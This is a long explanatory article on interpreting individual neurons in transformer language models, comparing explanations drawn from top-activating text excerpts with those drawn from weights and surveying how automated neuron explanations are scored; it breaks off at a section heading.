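# Interpreting individual neurons from their top-activating examples and from their weights, and where the two accounts conflict

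## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It does so with billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically to improve the predictions. Interpretability research tries to work out what the trained network computes, and one of its oldest objects of study is the neuron, a small unit that turns its inputs into a single number.

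One way to find out what a neuron does is to run the model on a lot of text and look at the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. Another is to look at the weights into and out of the neuron, which requires no text. Both methods produce explanations that sound convincing, but for some neurons the explanations don't match.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It starts by looking up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the term Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) use in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* for the vector that the model keeps updating at each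 token position. It is a few hundred numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to it.

A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, so that the vector at "bank" can come to depend on a "river" five words earlier. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately, and the neurons are in there. For layer ℓ, with r for the residual stream:

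r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

The unembedding matrix comes after the last layer and also holds one vector per token. The model takes the dot product of each vector with the final residual stream, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Since each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution, and each logit splits into the same parts. The simplest case that Elhage and colleagues consider is a transformer with no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding. Such a model can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it matches how often each token follows each other token. Larger models keep this direct path, which helps with pairs like "Barack"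 and "Obama". Layer normalisation complicates the sum because it rescales the vector before each layer uses it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one scaling factor per position for each normalisation, and that factor scales all the contributions equally.

### Plain and gated neurons

A plain neuron, the kind in older models such as GPT-2, has an input weight vector, an output weight vector and usually a constant called the bias. Writing x for the residual stream as the MLP receives it:

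activation = σ(w_in · x + bias)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w_out

Here σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example in which the incoming vector is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). A neuron with input weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, so its activation is 0.666. Another, with weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92), computes about −3.02, which ReLU turns into zero. A real MLP layer does the same with much longer vectors, and typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

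Neurons are a less arbitrary choice of unit to explain than the entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so nothing singles out the individual entries. Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity prevents this because it acts on each neuron's number separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for units in such a basis. The distinction matters in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that carry a given behaviour. They needed about a hundred times fewer units with neuron activations than with the entries of the MLP's output vector.

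Most current models have gated neurons. The usual variant is SwiGLU, which *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as a standard component both of ordinary models and of mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token through a few of many parallel MLPs. A gated neuron has a third weight vector, the gate, and multiplies two readings of the residual stream together:

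activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) is z divided by (1 + e^−z). For large positive z it is close to z, for large negative z it is close to zero, and in between it dips to a minimum of about −0.28.

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative. Suppose the gate product is 3, which Swish turns into 2.86. An input product of 2 then gives an activation of 5.7, while an input product of −2 gives −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. If the gate product is mildly negative, the activation is small and has the opposite sign to the input product, because Swish turns a gate product of −1, for example, into −0.27.

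The sign of a gated neuron's activation means nothing by itself, because flipping the signs of both the input and the output weights doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. Someone who collects only the highest activations may therefore miss the more interesting negative ones. For example, Gerstner and Schütze describe neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, which promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative.

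Papers don't all define a neuron's activation the same way. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), for instance, defines it as the gate's output alone. The full product is more useful for explaining a neuron because it multiplies the output vector.

### Trigger and effect

A neuron's input weights (with the gate, if there is one) determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it adds when it does. These are separate vectors, and the formula doesn't require them to relate to the same subject. An explanation can therefore describe two different things, the trigger (the inputs that make the neuron fire) and the effect (how its firing changes the model's output).

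*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "feature", its term for both neurons and learned directions. The text that activates this feature is mostly about business and financial competition, but its activation makes the model more likely to talk about war. Someone who saw only the trigger or only the effect would call it a business feature or a war feature, respectively, while the two together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Sometimes either the trigger or the effect has no simple description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a learned feature (not a neuron) that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple trigger.

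Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask that an explanation of a neuron get right both when it activates and how it affects the output. In their example, a neuron for "blue" should have a large activation on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should push the output towards or away from blue-related things. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction with two tests. An observational test checks whether the neuron activates on the text that the explanation picks out, and an intervention test checks whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. If a neuron passes the first test but fails the second, the concept is present in its activation, but there is no sign that the model uses it from that neuron.

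The effect is also the harder half of the explanation to determine in a deep model, because a neuron's output vector both shifts the logits directly, through the unembedding matrix, and changes the input to every later layer. The direct shift is the neuron's entire effect only in the last MLP layer.

### Evidence from weights and evidence from running the model

We can learn something about both halves through matrix multiplication alone. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that, in a one-layer model, multiplying a neuron's input weights by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token pushes the neuron's activation up or down. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix (vocabulary projection) shows which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers. Neither calculation requires running the model on text, so the results can be called "weights-only evidence".

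Work that begins with weights often goes on to experiments, and the term "weights-only" should not be stretched to cover those. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) first split a neuron's weight vector into components without running the model, which is a weights-only step. Then they delete one component from the weight vector, run the altered model on text, and check whether the neuron stops firing on the passages that match the component. This ablation experiment gives causal evidence, which the first step does not, but its result depends on which passages they chose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar division on the output side. They class vocabulary projection as correlative, and they class forcing a feature to a high value and observing the logits as a causal intervention.

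Analyzing a neuron's weights doesn't separate inputs that occur in text from combinations that never do. Running the model shows how the neuron behaves, but only on the text the model was given.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to explain. The leading account of polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network stores more features (properties of the input) than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

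*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which a network stores two features in a single number. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature can be recovered as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). This works unless both features are present, in which case h is 0 and both seem absent. If each feature appears independently in one of every hundred tokens, that failure happens once in ten thousand tokens. For rare features, this method therefore saves space with few errors. The errors come from interference, the disturbance that one feature causes when the network reads another.

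A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the features still do not overlap and no information is lost. Partly for reasons like this, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Some neurons that seem polysemantic may not have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that fire on "bank" in both its financial and riverside senses, and finds that most of the neurons shared between senses respond to the word form regardless of its sense.

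For some years, polysemanticity led researchers to look for substitutes for neurons. The main one was the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a layer's activity in a larger set of units, each meant to have one meaning. Later evidence has been more favourable to neurons than many expected. Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B picks the right verb form ("The parents" should lead to "are" and not "is"). When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activation, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Sparse autoencoder features did not give a more compact account. This suggests that single neurons are worth explaining, but the task is narrow and the sentences follow templates, so the result does not show that each of the 200 has a single meaning.

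### A toy neuron

An invented neuron is enough to set the two methods at odds. At any token, four features can each be present (1) or absent (0): A, B, D and E. A feature that is present adds its own direction to the residual stream, so the input product is a weighted sum, where each weight is the dot product of w_in with that feature's direction. The neuron is a plain one with ReLU:

activation = max(0, 3A + 2B + 0.5E − 1)

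D has a weight of zero. Let B mean that the current token is a particular token b. The neuron's output vector points exactly opposite to b's unembedding vector, so when the neuron fires, b becomes less likely to come next.

Two facts about the text matter as well. D accompanies every B, and E never occurs together with A or B.

| Features present | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 − 1 | 2 |
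| B alone | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| A with B | 3 + 2 − 1 | 4 |
| E alone | 0.5 − 1 | 0 |

Adding D to any row changes nothing. To measure the size of the effect, suppose that b's unembedding vector has length 1, the neuron's output vector is its exact negative, and the neuron is in the last layer. Ignoring rescaling, an activation of 1 then lowers b's logit by 1, which divides the odds of b against a token with an unchanged logit by about 2.7. An activation of 4 divides them by about 55.

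Suppose three people try to explain this neuron. The first uses a corpus that happens not to contain A, the neuron's strongest trigger, so her explanation leaves it out. Her top excerpts all have an activation of 1 and contain both B and D. She can't tell which of the two matters, so she writes "B or D".

The second person reads the input weights, finds 3 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for E, and writes "mainly A". He is right to leave out D. But A accounts for none of the firing in the first person's corpus, and the 0.5 weight for E never has any effect, because E is too weak to make the neuron fire alone and never occurs with A or B.

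The third reads only the output weights and writes "makes b less likely". This description is true whenever the neuron fires, but it can't be used to predict when that happens.

All three have done their sums correctly, and they have written three different explanations of one neuron.

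## How are top-activating examples collected, and what do they show?

The first person who explained the toy neuron worked from a list of excerpts. To make such a list for a real neuron, researchers choose a corpus, run the model on it and record the neuron's activation at every token. They keep the excerpts with the highest activations, remove duplicates, and display each excerpt with some surrounding text, marking every token's activation with a number or colour. One pass through the corpus gives the activations of every neuron in the model, so the compute needed per neuron is small.

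*exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* documents a typical run, designed to find 32 top-activating excerpts for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3 8B. Meta had not released the model's training text, so the team sampled 4 million segments of 128 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Storing every activation would take too much space, so the program kept a running list of each neuron's top 32 segments and stored only their positions in the corpus. It ranked segments by the activation at one fixed position, three quarters of the way through, which left text on both sides. The job took about 12 hours on one GPU and produced more than 14 million excerpts.

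Each of these excerpts is 64 tokens long, with the firing token in the middle. The reader sees the 32 tokens before it, but the model received about three times as many. If a neuron fired because of a name 60 tokens back, the name is not in the excerpt.

The activation values on individual tokens matter as much as the text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected excerpts for every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, they show a notice to shareholders in capitals, a Russian answer about datasets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The subjects are unrelated, but all four excerpts contain the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalents (ABLE, наборов, NOTABUG, stabilito). The highest-scoring automatically written description is a list of word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB".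 Without the token values, a reader would probably look for a shared subject and not find one.

Web text is repetitive, so a cookie notice that appears on thousands of sites could fill a neuron's whole list of top-activating examples and make the neuron look more specialised than it is. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for browsing gated neurons, includes each text only once per list, however many high activations it contains. This stops one long document from filling the list, but two documents with almost the same wording can still both appear.

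### How the choices shape the list

The procedure returns the excerpts that activate a neuron most, even if none of them activates it strongly. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of Dolma, a public corpus intended to contain only English and code. A neuron that responds to Finnish would still get a full list of examples from this corpus, but they would be other text that activates it weakly. Choi and colleagues combined web text with a million chatbot conversations because their model had been trained on both. They also put the standard opening of a Llama chat before each web excerpt, so the model processed the excerpts as user messages.

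The size of the corpus affects how extreme the examples are. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI's 2023 pipeline used the top 20 of 50,000 texts, or one in 2,500. Gerstner and Schütze took the top 16 of 45,734, a similar share. The Llama 3 run kept 32 of 4 million, or one in 125,000. A larger corpus is more likely to contain rare triggers, but it also makes the top examples less representative of the neuron's ordinary firing.

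In *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations* (2021), Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda tried to measure how much text is needed to find a neuron's top-activating examples. They studied BERT, and their "neurons" are the entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP units. They fed in 40 million Wikipedia sentences, kept the top 1,000 for each neuron, and counted how many new sentences entered that list with every further 100,000. They report that 96% of the list was fixed after about 2 million sentences, so one could stop early.

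The measurement doesn't support this. If the text comes in random order, a sentence that arrives after 2 million others has a one in 2,000 chance of entering the top thousand. A batch of 100,000 would then replace about 50 entries, or 5%, whatever the unit responds to. The low turnover is about what chance predicts, and only around a twentieth of the final thousand would come from the first 2 million sentences. The kind of sentence on the list may well settle early, but counting replacements can't show that. A few lists kept changing for much longer, including that of a unit for the United States. Oba and colleagues attribute this to the unit's very specific subject. They advise anyone who wants to use less text to make it more varied.

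To rank texts, researchers also have to reduce each text's activations to one number. Choi and colleagues use the maximum over tokens, while Oba and colleagues use the mean. Suppose one token has an activation of 8 and all the others have zero. The mean is 2 in a sentence of four tokens and 0.4 in a sentence of twenty, so the mean, unlike the maximum, favours short sentences. Oba and colleagues describe eight units in detail, and for all eight the top sentences are shorter on average than the corpus as a whole. The top sentences for one of them, a "short sentence neuron", have an average length of 3.5, against 18.9 for the corpus. Averaging may explain part of this difference in length.

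Input length limits what a neuron can respond to. Choi and colleagues give the model 95 tokens, including 30 for the chat opening, while Gerstner and Schütze allow 1,024. A neuron that fires when a character returns after several paragraphs can do so only in the longer texts.

Gated neurons need a list of examples for their lowest activations as well as their highest. Choi and colleagues make both lists, and sometimes the two are related. One neuron activates most negatively on excerpts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positively on excerpts that mention the eastern Sierra, east coast beers and a time stamp in what looks like US Eastern time.

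Two lists can still be too few, so Gerstner and Schütze keep four, one for each combination of signs of the gate and input products. Their example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose output vector points towards the word "again". Its highest activation, 3.48, occurs when both products are positive, and the top excerpts for that combination show no visible pattern. Its lowest, −5.12, occurs when the gate product is positive and the input product is negative, and the strongest activations for that combination come mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "later".

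The excerpts about "again" appear when both products are negative. The activation is then positive, so the neuron promotes "again", often at the word "once". But the negative gate product keeps these activations small. The largest is 1.58, too low to appear in an ordinary list of positive examples, although this combination makes up 17% of the neuron's activations.

Researchers can also sample examples from the whole range of activations. Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for GPT-2 Small that Gerstner and Schütze compare with their own, shows excerpts from several activation bands, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. Choi and colleagues used only the top-activating examples, but acknowledge that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on lower activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues warn that testing explanations only on the highest-activating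 inputs gives unreliable results.

### Real and synthetic images

Researchers used this method on image models first, where they could also construct an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Feucht and Bau trace this alternative to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed it in 2009. The procedure starts from a random image, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, it produced lines and curves for units in early layers and whole digits for units in late layers. Chris Olah and colleagues refined the technique in 2017, and OpenAI later published such pictures of every neuron in several vision models on a public website, Microscope.

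David Bau and colleagues took the regions of real images where a unit's activation was in its top 1% and compared them with the regions that a separate model had labelled "plane", "head" or "fur". Many units in the later layers matched an object. When they switched off a single "snow" unit, the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell by 9 to 10%.

Constructed images seemed to have an advantage over photographs. In photographs, a dog's eye nearly always appears with a dog's face, so the ones that strongly activate a unit can't easily show which of the two it responds to. An image built from scratch should contain only what excites the unit. Two experiments with human participants, run by overlapping teams and presented at conferences in 2021, tested whether people learn more from constructed images.

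Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied feature maps in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. A feature map is one filter applied across the whole image. Participants saw reference images that excite a feature map strongly and others that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, and they write that the result surprised them.

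In a second round, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% and about 65%. Seeing more examples, and seeing weakly activating ones, therefore helps. Experts did no better than lay people.

Testing people on photographs may give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs, which seems right. A more important limit is that the two test images came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, so the experiment shows that people can tell very strong activation from very weak, but doesn't test anything in between.

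The second experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people have some idea of which part of a picture excites a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

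| Reference images | Correct: which photograph excites the unit? | Correct: which covered copy excites it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 67% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| None | close to chance | 60% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tasks. In the covered-image task, people did no better with synthetic images than with photographs, and with either they scored only about seven percentage points higher than with no references. Choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63% without any knowledge of the unit. Strong examples of either kind help people recognise what excites a unit, but help them much less to find the part of the image responsible.

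### Text neurons and public browsers

Constructing the ideal input is harder with text. Oba and colleagues discuss a 2018 attempt by Nina Poerner and colleagues that could generate only texts of a preset length, and people struggled to see what those texts had in common. Collecting real text avoids this. The Llama 3 run closely follows a procedure that Mor Geva and colleagues used in 2020 on the MLP neurons of a small language model.

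A year later, Oba and colleagues collected examples on a much larger scale, from 82 million sentences in books, Wikipedia, tweets, film reviews and news. They kept 10,000 sentences per unit, far too many to read, so they used software to look for frequent words, patterns and sources. For one unit, 82% of the kept sentences came from social media, although tweets made up only about 2% of the corpus. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons.

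The browser Neuronpedia grew out of this work. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, says it began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, with data from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's earlier website of top-activating examples. For a while it was a game whose players submitted more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site has since moved mainly to sparse autoencoder features, and by March 2025 it held data on 11 models and more than 3 billion activations.

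A feature's page on Neuronpedia shows its top-activating excerpts, the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers most, and its activation density, which is the share of tokens on which it fires. Visitors can enter their own text and see the activations. Many pages have a short label written by a language model. One of the site's labelling methods gives the model 24 tokens around the highest activation and the top ten logits, so the label can describe what activates the feature, how the feature affects the output, or both.

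Top-activating examples can cover much more of a feature's activity than of a neuron's. Neuronpedia's page for one feature, which raises the logits of "dashboard" and its variants, lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens and a density of 0.003%. If the density comes from those prompts, the feature fired on fewer than a hundred tokens, and a short list of examples covers a good part of its activity. A gated neuron has some activation at practically every token, so sixteen excerpts out of 20 million tokens cover almost none of its activity.

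Another feature, from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, has no known activations on Neuronpedia, although the page lists a dataset of about 120 million tokens of chat text. The feature still has a list of promoted tokens because that list comes from the weights.

### What a list of examples supports

A list of top-activating examples shows which texts in a particular corpus activated the neuron most under a particular ranking rule. Texts not on the list may activate the neuron almost as much, and a different corpus may contain texts that activate it more.

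A highlighted token in a top-activating example marks where the neuron's activation was high, but not which part of the text caused it. Attention may have carried the decisive information from anywhere earlier in the text. To find the cause, one has to change the text and run the model again, for example by replacing one word at a time in Neuronpedia's test box. If the activation stays high when the highlighted word is replaced, the cause is elsewhere in the text.

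The list also doesn't show what effect the neuron has when it fires. A neuron's output goes only to later layers, so it can't affect the neuron's own activation on a given text. If the sign of its output vector were reversed, the neuron would push the model in the opposite direction, but its top-activating examples would stay the same.

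## How are written explanations of neurons scored on held-out text?

To explain a neuron from its top-activating examples, someone writes down what the examples have in common. The explanation also implies where the neuron should fire in other text. If a neuron "fires on the names of months", it should fire at "March" in an excerpt the writer never saw. To check this, researchers run the model on held-out text, which wasn't used to write the explanation, and compare the neuron's activations with what the explanation implies.

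### Explaining, simulating and comparing

OpenAI automated both the writing and the checking in 2023, and most later methods are variations on its procedure. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 did the rest in two separate roles. As the explainer, it received a neuron's top-activating excerpts, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. As the simulator, it received only the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicted the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

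score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the actual activation at token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, so the predictions don't need to be on the same scale as the activations.

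Suppose the explanation is "fires on the names of months" and the excerpt is "closed since March but", with one token per word. The simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0), but the actual activations are (0, 0, 8, 4) because the neuron stays partly active on the word after the month. The numerator is 50 and the two sums in the denominator are 44 and 75, so the score is 50/√3300, or 0.87.

In a randomly chosen excerpt, "we met last May", the simulator predicts activations of (0, 0, 0, 10), but the actual activations are (0, 3, 0, 3). The neuron also fires at "met", which the explanation doesn't cover, and the score is 15/√675, or 0.58. OpenAI's code pools the tokens of all excerpts before computing the correlation, which gives 0.70 for these eight tokens.

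A little over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger subject models. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting".

A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator applied a correct explanation badly, or that the neuron has no short explanation. All three probably contributed to the low scores. GPT-4 was worse than people at both writing explanations and simulating neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and used the neuron's responses to revise its explanation.

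GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and predicted activations from them, so an explanation could in principle score well by carrying information that helps GPT-4 but means nothing to a person. OpenAI therefore asked people to compare explanations, and they preferred the ones that scored well.

OpenAI also tried explaining directions in a layer's activations, which are weighted combinations of neurons. It started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulator's predictions. Repeating this in layer 10 produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, Bau Lab reports. Because the procedure fits each direction to the score, the high average doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

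### Top excerpts, random excerpts and ablation

In the worked example, the explanation scored lower on the random excerpt than on the top-activating one, as explanations typically do. In a top-activating excerpt, a few large activations dominate the sums, and the explainer wrote the explanation to fit such activations. A random excerpt contains mostly small activations, which may follow a different pattern or none.

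Random excerpts may also fail to test the explanation at all. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. About 90% of random 1,000-token samples would contain neither. The feature's activation would then be zero on every token, and the correlation would be undefined.

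OpenAI compromised by scoring explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, a method known as top-and-random scoring. The top-activating excerpts guarantee some strong activations, and the random ones are meant to catch explanations that are too broad.

The correlation counts an error of a given size equally, whether or not it would matter to the model. OpenAI's second measure, ablation scoring, takes this into account. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For comparison, the same text goes through the model again with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

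ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

If replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones changes the output by 0.002 on average, and replacing them with their mean changes it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. A score of zero means the explanation is no more useful than the mean.

Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. OpenAI found that ordinary correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used correlation instead. Even an ablation score tests only the explanation's account of what activates the neuron. The neuron's real output weights produce its effect during the test, so the explanation doesn't have to describe that effect.

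### Training the explainer and the simulator

Choi and colleagues adapted the procedure to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their explainer writes many candidate explanations for each neuron, and they keep the one with the highest simulator score. For the neuron that responds to the letters "ab", the list of word fragments scored 0.86, while four other candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

Scoring so many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so they trained a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, as the simulator. It was given an explanation and an excerpt, and trained to output the neuron's real activation at each token, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10. They also trained GPT-4o mini as an explainer, on the best of 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. The whole process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

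Each explanation was scored on 25 held-out excerpts, 20 top-activating and 5 random. On a set of 100 neurons, the automated explanations averaged 0.61, while those written by a human expert averaged 0.55. The expert was a member of the research team and could try several wordings and see how each scored.

The trained simulator may have favoured the automated descriptions, since it had learned from similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an untrained simulator, a larger Llama model that followed OpenAI's instructions. The automated descriptions still scored higher, by 0.38 to 0.34. But changing the simulator had lowered the score for the same descriptions of the same neurons from 0.61 to 0.38. The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's average of 0.151 is therefore weak evidence of how much explanations improved, especially as the neurons and the text were different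 too.

Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can learn links between an explanation's wording and a neuron's activations that no human reader would make. An explanation could then score well even if it is useless to people.

### Yes-or-no tests and newly written sentences

A simulator has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced tests for sparse autoencoder features that need less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and an excerpt and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model answers whether those tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia describes a version of fuzzing that uses excerpts from several activation levels, not only the top. The paper also includes a test of the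 effects of intervening on a feature.

These tests all use text from a corpus, but explanations can also be scored on text written for the test. Bau Lab describes one such method, Summarize and Score, by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues. A language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most, then writes new text that fits the summary. The score is the difference in average activation between this text and unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. The team tried the method on artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew, and it recovered 88% of the descriptions. It still recovered about 67% with a restricted corpus or a lot of added noise.

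New sentences written to test an explanation can show that a word on the top-activating list has no effect by itself, but they contain only what the explanation suggests. If a neuron fires on dogs and cats and the explanation is "dogs", every new sentence will be about dogs, the neuron will fire on all of them, and the explanation will look complete.

### Four measures instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures these failings separately, scoring each explanation for clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

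The clarity score compares sentences that a language model writes to fit the explanation with random excerpts from a corpus. Let P be the proportion of pairs (one written sentence and one random excerpt) in which the written sentence has the higher activation. Clarity is |2P − 1|, so it is 0.8 when P is 0.9 and zero when P is 0.5. One feature responds to the idiom "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". Sentences written from that description don't activate the feature much, so clarity is low.

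Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only. A language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present in each excerpt, and Puri and colleagues drop the excerpts where it is partly present. Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether other things also activate the neuron strongly. To calculate it, they rank the excerpts from highest to lowest activation. For each excerpt that contains the concept, they find the proportion of excerpts up to and including that one that contain it, then average these proportions.

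Responsiveness and purity can differ greatly for rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 excerpts contain the concept and the neuron fires on all 10, but 10 excerpts about something else activate it more strongly. The concept excerpts still rank above 980 of the 990 others, so responsiveness is 0.98. Purity is only 0.33, because the ten excerpts with the highest activations are all about something else.

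Faithfulness concerns the output. Puri and colleagues multiply the neuron's activation by various factors, some of them negative, let the model continue random texts, and count how many continuations contain the concept. If R₀ is that proportion with the neuron set to zero and R_max is the highest proportion at any factor:

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or zero if this is negative

A rise from 10% to 40% gives a score of 0.33. The measure doesn't work very well for neurons that make a concept less likely, because a drop in something already rare is hard to detect.

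They applied the framework to 1,000 of the Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues had described. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score did only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. So a high simulation score did not show that a neuron responded only to what its explanation described.

The framework also separates descriptions of triggers from descriptions of effects. The averages below are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The last row is for sparse autoencoder features described only by the tokens that their output vectors promote.

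| What was described, and from what | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, from top-activating examples | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Learned features, from top-activating examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Learned features, from promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Descriptions from promoted tokens were better at predicting the effect and worse on the other three measures. The near-zero faithfulness of neurons is harder to interpret because the interventions differed. For learned features, Puri and colleagues multiplied the highest activation they had observed, while for neurons they multiplied the activation at the current token. If that activation is close to zero, multiplying it by even a large factor may have little effect.

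The best-scoring method of writing explanations can depend on the measure. Choi and colleagues got higher simulation scores when they highlighted the strongly activating tokens for the explainer than when they gave it every activation as a number. Giving numbers scored slightly better on FADE's measures.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

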